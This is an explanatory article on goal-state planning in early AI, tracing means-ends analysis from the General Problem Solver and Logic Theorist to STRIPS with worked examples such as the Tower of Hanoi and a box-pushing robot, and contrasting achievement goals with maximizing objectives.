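# Means-ends analysis and goal-state planning from the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

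## What does it mean to give a program a goal?

Goal-state planning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) for finding a sequence of actions that makes a chosen condition true. A programmer gives the program a description of the present situation, a list of actions with their effects, and the goal condition, and the program searches for a sequence that works. Means-ends analysis is one way to guide that search. The program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then picks an action that reduces it. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) around this idea from 1957 on. At the start of the 1970s, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson adapted it for a robot in a program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver).

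People who write about the dangers of advanced AI also speak of a machine's goals, but they often mean a quantity for the machine to maximize rather than a state for it to reach. The difference is easy to miss because ordinary speech uses "goal" for both. "My goal is to finish the thesis" has the same grammar as "my goal is to earn as much as I can," but a person can complete only the thesis goal.

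### One robot, one box, three rooms

Take a building with three rooms in a row: an office, a corridor and a storeroom. A robot stands in the office and a box stands in the storeroom. The robot must bring the box to the office.

A *state* is a complete description, within the program's model, of how things are at one moment. This model records only where the robot and the box are, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. It leaves out the lamp on the desk and the charge in the battery, so the program's calculations can't take them into account.

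An *operator* is a modelled action that turns one state into another. The robot can go through a door or push the box through a door. Each action can use either of two doors in either direction, which makes eight operators. Pushing applies only if the robot and the box are in the same room, a requirement called a *precondition*. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) warned readers not to confuse an operator with the routine that moves the robot's wheels. Applying an operator is a step in a calculation, and a program may apply thousands of them without moving the robot.

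The *goal condition* here is "the box is in the office". A state either meets it or does not, and any state that meets it is a *goal state*. Three of the nine states qualify, because the condition leaves open where the robot ends up. A goal condition can be looser still. Nilsson and Fikes wrote the task "push a box to place b" as a formula of logic:

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

The formula means that some object u is a box and is at b, so any box at b satisfies it. A yes-or-no task like this is an *achievement goal*.

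A *plan* is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a goal state. The shortest plan here has four steps: go to the corridor, go to the storeroom, push the box to the corridor, and push it to the office. In his foreword to Allen, Hendler and Tate's *Readings in Planning*, Nilsson recalled that "planning" in early AI meant solving a simplified version of a problem and using that solution as a guide to the full one. Around 1970, he and his colleagues began to use "plan" for a detailed program of action.

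Together, these pieces make up the classical planning problem. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the problem as finding a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into any one of a set of goal states, in a world that changes only when a single agent acts.

Giving a machine a goal does not require it to want anything. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, treats a goal as a data structure that occupies some 100 to 150 words of computer memory, although he also writes that goals describe the situations GPS "wishes to obtain". To give such a program a goal is to store a description in memory and run procedures that compare other descriptions with it.

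### Why trying every sequence fails

*Search* is the process of generating candidates until one passes a test. The crudest search applies every available operator to the initial state, then every available operator to each of the results, and so on until it reaches a goal state. If 10 operators are available in every state, there are 10 sequences of length one, 100 of length two, and 10ⁿ of length n. A computer that checks a million sequences a second can check all the ten-step sequences in under three hours. The twelve-step sequences would take it more than eleven days and the twenty-step sequences more than three million years, and a computer ten times as fast could check sequences only one step longer in the same time.

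Many of these sequences are pointless, such as the robot going through a door, coming back, and going through again. A program can record the states it has reached and avoid exploring any of them twice, which makes the problem trivial when there are only nine states. But the number of states also grows quickly. With ten rooms and ten boxes there are 10¹¹ states, and each further box multiplies that number by ten. Nilsson and Fikes rejected trying every applicable operator as impractical because they expected that quite a large number of operators might apply in any state, which would make the tree of states too big.

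Newell, Shaw and Simon had already met the difficulty in logic. Their Logic Theorist, the forerunner of GPS, looked for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Their 1958 paper, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. The number of years has no lasting significance, because it depends on that method and on a machine that performed about 15,000 operations a second. The lasting problem is how quickly search time grows, since even the Logic Theorist's running time rose sharply with every additional step in a proof.

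In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1976 text of their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon say that stating a problem means specifying a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. For the robot, the generator strings operators into sequences, and the test checks whether the box is in the office at the end of a sequence.

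Newell and Simon's "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry: Symbols and Search" (1976) separates knowing what one is looking for from knowing how to get it. In chess, for example, checking whether a king is in checkmate is simple, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves. The paper uses the same distinction to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without already knowing it. Its answer is that a searcher who has a test for a solution can recognize one without having seen it before.

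On this view, the skill lies in the generator. Newell and Simon used the equation AX + B = CX + D as an example. A program could try numbers for X until one fits, or it could compare the equation with the form a solution must have, "X = some number", and remove the differences: subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C. The second generator produces no wrong steps, so its search does not branch. Most problems have no such generator and require heuristics, rules of thumb that tend to help but guarantee nothing. Means-ends analysis is the heuristic that GPS made famous. Heuristics usually delay the combinatorial explosion but seldom prevent it. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no generator could do better than another except by luck.

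Heuristics often involve numbers, which can make the two kinds of goal hard to tell apart. Chess programs of the time scored positions by rough measures of how promising they looked, and best-first search continues from whichever candidate seems closest to the goal. These scores estimate how close the program is to success but do not define success. A program can be designed to raise or lower many quantities and still have checkmate, a yes-or-no condition, as its goal.

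### As many boxes as possible

Suppose instead that the storeroom holds five boxes and the same robot must bring as many as possible to the office. A yes-or-no test no longer captures the instruction, because three boxes in the office are better than two, and four are better than three. The robot now has a *maximizing objective*, a quantity for which more is always better.

The usual way to write down such an objective is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number expressing how strongly the agent, or the person who set the task, prefers it. The obvious choice is the number of boxes delivered, from 0 to 5. Somebody who badly needs one box and has little use for the fifth might instead assign the values 0, 10, 14, 16, 17 and 17.5. Both rules put the outcomes in the same order.

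The two rules can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for exactly three trips with one box each. The robot can either make those trips or load all five boxes onto a trolley, which has a 70 percent chance of reaching the office and otherwise tips over in the doorway and delivers nothing. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is the number of boxes delivered, the trips have an expected utility of 3 and the trolley has 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes the trolley. Under the other rule, three boxes have a utility of 16 and five have 17.5. The trolley's expected utility is then 0.7 × 17.5 = 12.25, so the robot makes the trips.

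STRIPS did not need this arithmetic. Each operator in its model leads from one state to another with no probabilities attached, and as Fikes and Nilsson later acknowledged, it assumed that only the planned actions change the world. A goal condition can still be treated as a utility function with only two values, 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, so the two ideas are less distinct than the example of the two robots suggests.

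### Three questions for any goal-directed system

The word "goal" settles little by itself. It is more useful to ask the following of any system that supposedly has one:

1. What counts as success?
2. How does the system rank two plans that both succeed?
3. When does it stop?

The robot with one box succeeds if it reaches any state in a given set. For the robot with five boxes, there is no such set unless someone chooses a threshold, such as three boxes. Without a threshold, an outcome can only be better or worse than another.

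A goal condition alone cannot rank the plans that satisfy it. The four-step plan passes the test, and so does a plan in which the robot wanders between the corridor and the storeroom six times before it touches the box. If the designers prefer the short plan, they have to add that preference, for instance by assigning a cost to each step and searching for the plan with the lowest total. The robot project that gave rise to STRIPS also prompted A*, an algorithm for finding minimum-cost paths. A system can therefore combine an achievement goal with a graded preference among the ways of reaching it. For the robot with five boxes, the utility function already ranks plans by what they deliver, but it doesn't penalize wandering unless fewer boxes are delivered as a result.

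A planner stops searching when it has found a plan, and a robot stops acting when the goal condition holds. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) includes a flowchart of GPS with an exit labeled "Goal achieved". When the Stanford robot carried out a STRIPS plan, a monitoring program checked after every step whether the goal was already true, so the robot skipped steps that had become unnecessary.

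A program can also stop before it reaches its goal. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) got a 1963 version of the Logic Theorist running again and set it to begin no new subproblems after 20,000 machine cycles on a theorem. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems it attempted and stopped without proving the other seven. The limit was part of the search rather than the goal, which was still unmet in those seven cases. Similarly, the instruction given to the robot with five boxes doesn't specify what counts as enough, so something else has to end its work, such as an empty storeroom, a flat battery or a limit set by its designers.

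### From the Logic Theorist to STRIPS

Histories usually give 1956 as the date of the Logic Theorist, which is right for the design and a little early for the results.

- **1955–1956.** Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the memoir *Allen Newell*, from the National Academies Press. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, described it in a paper dated 12 July 1956 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. No computer had yet run it. As Shrager recounts, family members and students acted out parts of the program by hand.
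- **Late 1956–1957.** The program ran on JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Chapter 2 of *Principia*.
- **1957–1959.** Newell dates the first version of GPS to 1957. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, set it out in a paper of 30 December 1958, and the team presented GPS at a conference in Paris the following June.
- **October 1970.** Nilsson and Fikes described STRIPS in a technical note while they were still programming it.
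- **September 1971.** Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented the program at a conference in London.

The difference between the two kinds of goal matters for some arguments about AI risk. These arguments assume a machine that always has a reason to get more of something, and a machine that only has to make one condition true may not fit that assumption.

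## How did the General Problem Solver work?

GPS worked on *objects*, which were anything a programmer could describe to it, such as a formula of logic or an arrangement of disks on pegs. In a puzzle, an object is a state. A typical problem consisted of a starting object, a target object and a list of operators.

Newell, Shaw and Simon explained means-ends analysis with an everyday example in Computers and Automation (1959). A parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone. Whenever something blocks a means, removing that obstacle becomes the next goal.

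### Three types of goal

GPS had three types of goal, with a method for each:

- *Transform object A into object B.* GPS matches A against B. If they are the same, it has achieved the goal. Otherwise it picks the most important difference and sets up a subgoal to reduce it. If that produces a new object A′, GPS sets up another subgoal, to transform A′ into B.
- *Reduce difference D between A and B.* GPS looks for an operator that affects differences of this sort and sets up a subgoal to apply it to A.
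- *Apply operator Q to object A.* GPS checks whether A has the form that Q requires, which is its precondition. If so, it produces the new object. If not, the mismatch is itself a difference, and GPS sets up a subgoal to remove it.

The methods called one another. A transform goal led to a reduce goal, which led to an apply goal, and a blocked apply goal led back to comparing two objects. The goals formed a tree with the original problem at the top. GPS worked on one goal at a time, moving down to a new subgoal or back up to the parent goal.

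The designers called the underlying principle subgoal reduction, which means replacing a goal with a set of easier ones. They did not think the principle was obvious, and noted that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it.

In one of their logic examples, GPS has to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where the dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊃ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". It has twelve rules for rewriting formulas. GPS matches the two formulas and first finds a difference in position, because R is on the left and should be on the right. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", so GPS applies it and gets (¬P ⊃ Q)·R.

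The next match finds a ⊃ in the left part where the target has an ∨. GPS first tries rule 5, which exchanges A ∨ B for ¬(¬A·¬B). But rule 5 applies only to an ∨ here, so GPS would first have to change the ⊃, which it is already trying to do. GPS rejects that subgoal and tries rule 6, which turns A ⊃ B into ¬A ∨ B. This gives (P ∨ Q)·R, since two negations cancel. One more swap produces the target. The run takes 16 goals, including the rejected one.

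### The table, the ordering and the tests

GPS looked up suitable operators in a *table of connections*, which had a row for each kind of difference, a column for each operator, and a mark wherever the operator could change that difference. For logic, the programmers filled in the table themselves, but they pointed out that a program could work out the entries by comparing the two sides of each rule. Rule 1, for example, has A and B in opposite orders on its two sides, so it affects position.

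GPS also had a list of differences, ordered from most to least difficult. For logic, a missing variable came first, followed by a surplus variable, a variable that occurs too rarely or too often, a wrong sign, a wrong connective, wrong grouping and wrong position. A difference in the whole formula outranked any difference in part of it, which is why GPS moved R before it dealt with the connective inside the brackets. The designers advised removing a difficult difference even if this introduced easier ones.

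GPS also used this list to prune the tree. If a subgoal concerned a difference no easier than the one it was meant to help with, GPS rejected the subgoal before working on it, as it did with rule 5. Without such a test, the program could keep replacing a problem with an equally hard one.

GPS-2-2, the version that Newell documented in 1963, had several further tests. It checked whether a new goal or formula duplicated one already in memory. It screened operators before setting up a goal to apply them, and rejected a rule for "or" if the formula had a ⊃. It also limited the depth of the tree, the number of machine cycles and the complexity of formulas. On the same logic problem, this version needed ten goals, six fewer than the older program. Four of those six were separate goals for comparing a formula with a rule's required form, which the newer program did as part of applying the rule.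 The other two belonged to the dead end with rule 5.

These tests saved time but could remove a branch that contained the solution. GPS might discard a subgoal because it looked harder than its parent, even if that subgoal was the only way to reach the solution.

### Three disks

The Tower of Hanoi shows the method at its best. Three disks, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and pegs B and C are empty. The player has to move the whole stack to C one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

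Suppose GPS has three differences, one for each disk that is not on its target peg, and the large disk's difference counts as the hardest and the small disk's as the easiest. The table of connections links each difference to the operator that moves that disk to its target peg. A disk can move only if no smaller disk is on the peg it leaves or the peg it goes to.

GPS compares the starting position with the target and picks the hardest difference, which is that the large disk should be on C. It sets up a goal to move the disk there, but the two smaller disks are in the way and must both be on B first. GPS now aims for that position, and the hardest difference from it is that the medium disk should be on B. The small disk blocks this move because it sits on top of the medium one. The small disk can't go to B, where the medium disk has to go, so it must go to C. Nothing blocks that move, so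 GPS can apply its first operator.

| Move | Why GPS makes it | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small disk to C | Frees the medium disk to go to B | large, medium | – | small |
| 2. Medium disk to B | Uncovers most of the way for the large disk | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small disk to B | Empties C for the large disk | large | medium, small | – |
| 4. Large disk to C | Removes the hardest difference | – | medium, small | large |
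| 5. Small disk to A | Frees the medium disk to go to C | small | medium | large |
| 6. Medium disk to C | Removes the next difference | small | – | large, medium |
| 7. Small disk to C | Removes the last difference | – | – | large, medium, small |

After move 2, GPS returns to the goal of clearing the way for the large disk. The small disk is now on the wrong peg, so GPS moves it in move 3. After move 4, the large disk is in place and never moves again, and GPS returns to the original goal. The hardest remaining difference is now the position of the medium disk, which the small disk again blocks.

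In the Tower of Hanoi, every blocked move creates a subgoal about a smaller disk, so the test for difficulty never rejects a useful subgoal. GPS makes no wrong moves and solves the three-disk puzzle in seven, the minimum. The number of moves still grows fast with the number of disks. Jsoftware gives it as 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks, or 511 for nine. A good ordering of differences means GPS doesn't have to search for the solution, but it doesn't reduce the number of moves required.

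### The student at the blackboard

Newell, Shaw and Simon built GPS as both a program for solving problems and a theory of how people solve them. In their 1961 paper *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, Newell and Simon tested the theory by comparing the program's trace, a printed record of its goals, with what one engineering student said while working on the same problem.

The student had to turn the formula (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q) into ¬(¬Q·P), using the same twelve rules as GPS. He did not know that this was symbolic logic and saw the task as rearranging letters, dots, wedges, horseshoes and tildes. He told the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote the result on the blackboard. The student talked aloud as he worked, and Newell and Simon could compare the transcript, called the *protocol*, with the program's trace.

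The trace contains 19 goals. The target has no R, so GPS begins by trying to delete R. Rule 8 allows it to keep one half of an "and" and drop the other. Keeping the left half loses Q, and keeping the right half loses P. GPS ranks restoring a missing variable as harder than deleting a surplus one, so it rejects both attempts. The student also began by considering rule 8 but gave it up because he would lose either the P or the Q.

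Next, GPS tries rule 7, which can merge (A ∨ B)·(A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B·C) and so reduce two Rs to one. The rule applies only when each half contains an ∨, so GPS uses rule 6 on the left half and then on the right, producing (¬R ∨ ¬P)·(R ∨ Q). Rule 7 still doesn't fit, because one R is negated and the other is not. Rule 6 can make the signs match, but only by bringing back the ⊃ that GPS just removed. GPS rejects the goal of removing it again and has nothing left to try. The student also went from rule 6 to rule 7, noticed the mismatched sign, fixed it by bringing back a ⊃, and said he was lost.

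The student and GPS differed clearly in two ways. The student applied rule 6 to both halves in one step, whereas GPS changed them one at a time. After seeing the mismatched sign, the student also said he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and asked the experimenter to do that instead. GPS reached the same formula by changing the right half back. It had no procedure for judging an earlier step to be a mistake and replacing it.

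The first of these is less damaging than it may look. In *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their theory as of 1970, Simon and Newell held that people search serially and that no laboratory had observed anyone exploring separate parts of a problem at once. The student could apply one rule to two halves of a formula and still be following a single line of attack. His remark about what he should have done is harder to accommodate, because he had to remember something of how he had reached the present formula and have an opinion about it.

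The match in the order of ideas is striking, but it is weak evidence for a general theory of thought because it covers only one student and the start of one problem. The designers had also built GPS to describe the behavior of students in these experiments, and the research strategy that Simon and Newell set out in 1970 includes changing a program until it fits the human data better. Such a program needs testing on people and problems that were not used to design it.

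The trace and the student's first attempt both ended in a dead end, but the 1959 paper in Computers and Automation had already shown a way out for the same pair of formulas. Because means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, the designers gave GPS a fourth method, called planning, which solves a simplified problem first. It ignores the connectives, the signs and the order of the letters, so the starting formula becomes (PR)(QR) and the target becomes (PQ). GPS quickly finds several candidate plans for this simplified problem. The first fails on the real formulas. The second succeeds by extracting the left half, extracting the right half, and combining them with rule 12, which derives A ⊃ C from A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C. With the details filled in, the run takes 25 goals. The successful plan starts with rule 8, which both GPS and the student had rejected because either half alone lacks a letter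 that the target needs.

### How general was it?

GPS was called "general" because its goals and methods were separate from the *task environment*, which contained everything specific to a subject. In their 1959 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave trigonometry as a second subject. With new operators and a new table, but nearly the same differences, GPS could prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 in 33 goals. It had no rule of thumb such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines", and it reached the proof by a more cumbersome version of that approach.

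By 1963 the core of GPS-2-2 took up about 4,700 words of storage, separate from the task environments for logic, which took up 2,100, and for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which took up 900. Newell listed only these two environments as complete. Adding another required operators, a table of connections, an ordering of differences, and routines for comparing objects and screening operators.

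George Ernst, then a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked with Newell to find out how many kinds of task the same core could handle. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) treated this as a question of notation, which had to be rich enough to express many kinds of task yet uniform enough for one set of methods to work on all of them. Their book *GPS* (1969), a revision of a 1966 thesis, reported the results on eleven tasks.

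| Task | What GPS had to find | Actions that served as operators |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | A way to get everyone across a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on a bank | Boat trips |
| Father and sons | A way across a river in a boat that holds the father or both sons | Boat trips |
| Tower of Hanoi | A way to move the stack to another peg | Moves of a disk |
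| Monkey and bananas | A way for a monkey to reach hanging bananas | Walking, pushing a box, climbing, grasping |
| Three coins | A way to make three coins match in exactly three moves | Turning over two coins |
| Water jugs | A way to measure out an amount that neither jug holds | Filling, emptying and pouring |
| Bridges of Königsberg | A walk that crosses each of seven bridges once | Crossing a bridge |
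| Integration | The integral of a formula | Rules of calculus and algebra |
| Predicate calculus | A proof of a theorem | Rules of inference |
| Parsing | The grammatical structure of a sentence | Rules of grammar |
| Letter series | The continuation of a sequence of letters | Steps that build up a description of the pattern |

For each task, a person had to describe the initial object and the target, write the operators, choose and rank the differences, and connect the differences to the operators. GPS solved ten of the eleven tasks. The exception was the bridges of Königsberg, where Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no walk crosses every bridge exactly once. GPS could fail to find such a walk, but it could not reason about why none existed.

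The result supports a limited claim of generality. For the first time, one set of methods worked on puzzles, calculus and grammar. But the examples were small, and a program written for any one of them could have solved it more easily. More importantly, people had done part of the problem-solving before GPS started. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, someone had to tell the program that the large disk's position was the hardest difference to remove, which is most of what there is to understand about the puzzle.

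### What a good ordering does

Reversing that advice shows how much it helps. Suppose GPS treats the small disk as the hardest difference and the large one as the easiest. It immediately moves the small disk to C, where it belongs. Next it tries to move the medium disk to C, but the small disk is in the way. Clearing it would mean working on a harder difference for the sake of an easier one, so GPS rejects the subgoal and gets stuck after one move.

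Switching off the test gets the program going again, but it then takes 13 moves instead of seven, nine of them with the small disk. It puts the small disk on C, takes it off to let the medium disk in, and puts it back on top. Both disks then have to leave C so that the large disk can move.

In *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, Ernst (1969) built a formal model of the program to prove which properties of its differences and operators would guarantee success. The main requirement is that the table of differences and operators have a triangular form. Roughly, it must be possible to rank the differences by difficulty so that GPS can remove each one without bringing back a harder one. Intermediate steps, such as satisfying an operator's precondition, may disturb only easier differences. GPS can then remove the hardest difference permanently, then the next hardest, and so on until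 none remain.

The Tower of Hanoi meets the requirement when the large disk comes first. Moving a disk may require moving smaller ones but never a larger one, so once the large disk has reached C it can stay there. If the small disk comes first, the requirement fails at the second step.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle fits Ernst's conditions less neatly. Somebody has to row the boat back after every crossing but the last, so each return trip undoes part of what the program has achieved, and at one point two people have to go back together. GPS still solved the puzzle. Ernst's conditions guarantee success where they hold, but GPS may also succeed where they don't, through search and some luck. In those cases, removing a difference isn't guaranteed to be lasting progress. STRIPS, which reused means-ends analysis for a robot, inherited this weakness.

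### When GPS was finished

GPS succeeded when the latest object matched the target. The target did not have to be fully specified. Newell, Shaw and Simon pointed out that in chess, any checkmate of the opponent would do.

GPS used its ordering of differences and its tests for subgoals only to find a solution. It did not rank solutions, and no part of the program favored a short proof over a long one.

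GPS stopped at the first solution it found. In the 1963 version, success on the last subgoal passed up the tree from goal to goal until it reached the top, and the program quit. This fits what Simon called *satisficing*, accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Like the Logic Theorist, GPS could also stop without success. If someone wanted more than one solution, the program could continue, because Newell designed goals so that GPS could attempt them again. A second success on the same theorem would yield a different proof, and the person reading the printout would choose between the two.

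## How did STRIPS plan for a robot?

A short list can record the position of every disk in the Tower of Hanoi, but a robot that moves boxes between rooms needs a record of walls, doors, objects and their positions, most of it irrelevant to any particular task. The robot group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote these facts as sentences of logic so that a theorem prover could work out what followed from them. In the group's first planner, the theorem prover also did the planning, and the group developed STRIPS in response to the problems this caused.

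### Planning by proving a theorem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes hoped for a program that would choose its actions by proving in formal logic that they would achieve its goal. Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) showed how to do this with QA3, a theorem prover he had developed at SRI.

In Green's system, every fact that can change carries the name of the state in which it holds. AT(object, b, s₁) means that the object is at place b in state s₁. An action is a function that takes one state and returns the next. One of Green's axioms describes a push from b to c:

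∀s (AT(object, b, s) ⊃ AT(object, c, push(object, b, c, s)))

In words, if the object is at b in any state s, it is at c in the state that results from pushing it from b to c. Another axiom describes a push from c to d in the same way.

Suppose the object is at b in s₁ and the robot has to get it to d. The user asks QA3 to prove that there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If no state has the object at d, then no state has it at c, because a push from c would bring it to d. By the same reasoning, no state has it at b. But it is at b in s₁, so the assumption is false. Along the way, QA3 keeps track of which state would have the object at d, and by the end of the proof it has this description:

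push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

Read from the inside out, this is the plan: push the object from b to c, then from c to d.

The axioms mention only the pushed object, so it does not follow from them that a chair at e is still there after the first push, though most people would say it is. Green had to add an axiom that every other object stays where it was, and QA3 had to apply it after each action to each object whose position mattered later. Other kinds of fact, such as whether a door is open, need their own axioms. Ten kinds of action and twenty kinds of fact make 200 pairs, and for most of them the axiom would only state that nothing changes. Green called this difficulty the *frame problem*, a name he took from McCarthy. The "frame" is the frame of reference, the set of conditions that matter in a given state.

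A planner can't avoid the problem just by listing the facts each action changes, as Raphael (1970) showed in *Research and Applications* with an example of two stacked boxes. If the robot pushes the lower box from B to C, the obvious changes are the positions of the robot and that box. But the description may also contain the derived fact that the upper box is at B, which is now false even though it isn't on the action's list.

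Raphael saw the frame problem as a practical one, like finding a winning move in chess, where a straightforward method exists but takes far too long. He imagined a modest robot with 1,000 facts in its model, six plausible actions in any state, and tasks that take four actions. A search might produce about 1,000 states, and copying all the facts for each state would require a million entries. If each action changed about three facts, recording only the changes would be manageable, as long as the program could keep track of which original facts still held.

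Nilsson and Fikes also objected that Green's planner ran two different searches as one. The first moves from state to state to find which action to take next, while the second draws conclusions within a single state to find whether an action is possible. A general theorem prover treats both as steps in a proof, which led to what they called "gross inefficiency".

### What an operator leaves alone

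STRIPS took actions out of the logic. A state in STRIPS is a set of formulas without state names, and an operator is a recipe for editing the set. The operator for pushing object k from m to n has three parts:

- **Precondition:** the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- **Delete list:** the robot is at m; k is at m.
- **Add list:** the robot is at n; k is at n.

To apply the operator, STRIPS removes the formulas on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and leaves everything else as it was. The chair stays at e because the operator doesn't mention it. Fikes and Nilsson later called this the "STRIPS assumption" and considered it, together with the operator format, arguably their most important technical contribution.

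The convention also reduced the storage needed. STRIPS kept all formulas in one common memory and described each new state with two short lists, one of formulas removed from the initial state and one of formulas added to it. Before attempting a proof about a state, the program marked that state's formulas as visible and hid the rest.

STRIPS still had to handle derived facts such as Raphael's. Nilsson and Fikes treated some kinds of fact, such as an object's position, as primitive, and required every derived formula to carry a list of the primitive facts it depended on. "Box 1 is next to box 2" depends on the positions of both boxes, so STRIPS stops relying on it once either position has changed. This would help with Raphael's upper box only if the programmer had entered its position as a consequence of the lower box's position. If the upper box had a position of its own in the model, the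 model would still place it there after the push, in mid-air.

Fikes and Nilsson admitted in 1993 that their solution to the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and that many years passed before anyone gave it a satisfactory formal meaning. Their 1970 note already contains an example of the flaw. Its rule deleted any formula that mentioned a fact on the delete list or a more general version of that fact. Applied literally, the rule would also have deleted, at the first push, the general law that an object in one place is not in another. They knew that the rule might delete too much, but they wanted to be sure that a consistent state would never become contradictory.

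### The definition that later planners kept

Much later work dropped the theorem prover and kept the lists. In the resulting *propositional* version of STRIPS, a planning problem has four parts:

- F, a finite set of facts, each of which is either true or false;
- I, the facts that are true in the initial state;
- O, a set of operators, each with a precondition Pre, an add list Add and a delete list Del, all of them sets of facts from F;
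- G, the facts that must be true at the end.

A state s is the set of facts that are true in it. An operator applies in s if s contains everything in Pre, and it leads to the successor state

s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

where \ means "without" and ∪ means "together with". A plan is valid if each operator applies when its turn comes and the last state contains everything in G.

For the robot with one box and three rooms, F has six facts, one for each room the robot can be in and one for each room the box can be in. I contains "robot in office" and "box in storeroom", and G contains only "box in office". After two moves, the state is {robot in storeroom, box in storeroom}. Pushing the box to the corridor deletes both facts and adds {robot in corridor, box in corridor}. One more push gives {robot in office, box in office}, which includes G, so the plan is valid.

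Six facts can form 64 sets, but only nine describe a possible situation. The planner stays within these nine only because somebody wrote the delete lists correctly. If the pushing operator did not delete "box in storeroom", the planner would place the box in two rooms at once, and nothing in the definition would rule that out.

The order of the formula also matters. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes STRIPS as deleting first and adding afterward. A pushing operator in the 1971 paper deletes every record of what the robot is next to, including the box it is pushing, and then adds back the record for that box. If the planner added first, the deletion would remove the record that the robot is next to the box.

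The original program differed from this definition in two ways. Its goals could be any formula, such as "some box is at b", whereas G is a plain list of facts. Also, a fact missing from a propositional state is false, whereas a formula missing from a state in the original was only one the program might be unable to prove. In both versions, the test at the end is the same regardless of the plan's length.

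### From an unfinished proof to the next action

STRIPS handled actions outside the logic, so it needed another way to choose among them, and it drew on GPS for this. Fikes had learned to build problem solvers in the GPS tradition at Carnegie Mellon University before he came to SRI in 1969, while Nilsson's group had been working with logic. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson say they took GPS as their model and then had to decide what a "difference" was when the state was a set of formulas and the goal was another formula.

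Their answer was to use the proof that failed. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current state. If the proof gets stuck, whatever remains unproved is the difference, and an operator is relevant if something on its add list would allow the proof to continue. Nobody had to write a table of connections between differences and operators, as the programmers of GPS did, because the add lists already contained that information. Fikes and colleagues summarize the procedure as a loop:

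1. Select a subgoal and try to prove it from the current state. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
2. Choose an operator whose add list would let the proof continue.
3. Make that operator's precondition the new subgoal and return to step 1.
4. If the subgoal just proved is the main goal, stop. Otherwise, apply the operator whose precondition it was and return to step 1 with the new state.

Nilsson and Fikes illustrate this with a robot at place a and three boxes at b, c and d. The robot has to bring the boxes together, so the goal is that all three are at some place x.

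STRIPS can't prove this from the initial state, but it can prove part of it. If x is b, box 1 is already there, and the proof lacks only boxes 2 and 3. There are similar partial proofs for c and d. Only the push operator has a box's position on its add list, and STRIPS can fill in its details in several ways. Suppose it chooses to push box 2 to b. This requires the robot and box 2 to be in the same place. Box 2 is at c and the robot is at a, so the new difference is the robot's position. The operator for moving the robot can remove this difference, and its only precondition, that the robot be somewhere, is already true. STRIPS therefore applies this operator first, moving the robot from a to c in its model.

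STRIPS can now prove the push's precondition, so it applies the push and returns to the main goal. This time the proof lacks only box 3, and STRIPS uses the same reasoning to add another move and another push.

| Operator applied | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | a | b | c | d |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c | d |
| Push box 2 from c to b | b | b | b | d |
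| Go from b to d | d | b | b | d |
| Push box 3 from d to b | b | b | b | b |

STRIPS chose the first push before choosing the move that precedes it in the plan. When STRIPS selects an operator as relevant, the operator's position in the plan is not yet determined. STRIPS works backward from the goal to find useful operators and forward from the initial state to apply them.

Gathering the boxes at c or d would also have taken four steps. Nothing in the goal favors b, and STRIPS did not compare the alternatives. According to Nilsson and Fikes, Green's planner had been unable to solve this problem, although it solved a simpler version that needed only two operators.

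### Three tasks and an unnecessary climb

Nilsson and Fikes tested STRIPS in a more realistic setting, a corridor with four rooms. The robot started in room 1, which also held three boxes and a light switch too high for it to reach. STRIPS had seven operators, for moving to a location, moving next to an object, pushing, going through a door, climbing onto a box, climbing off it and turning on a light. Each *node* in its search tree combined a state with a list of goals still to be achieved from that state.

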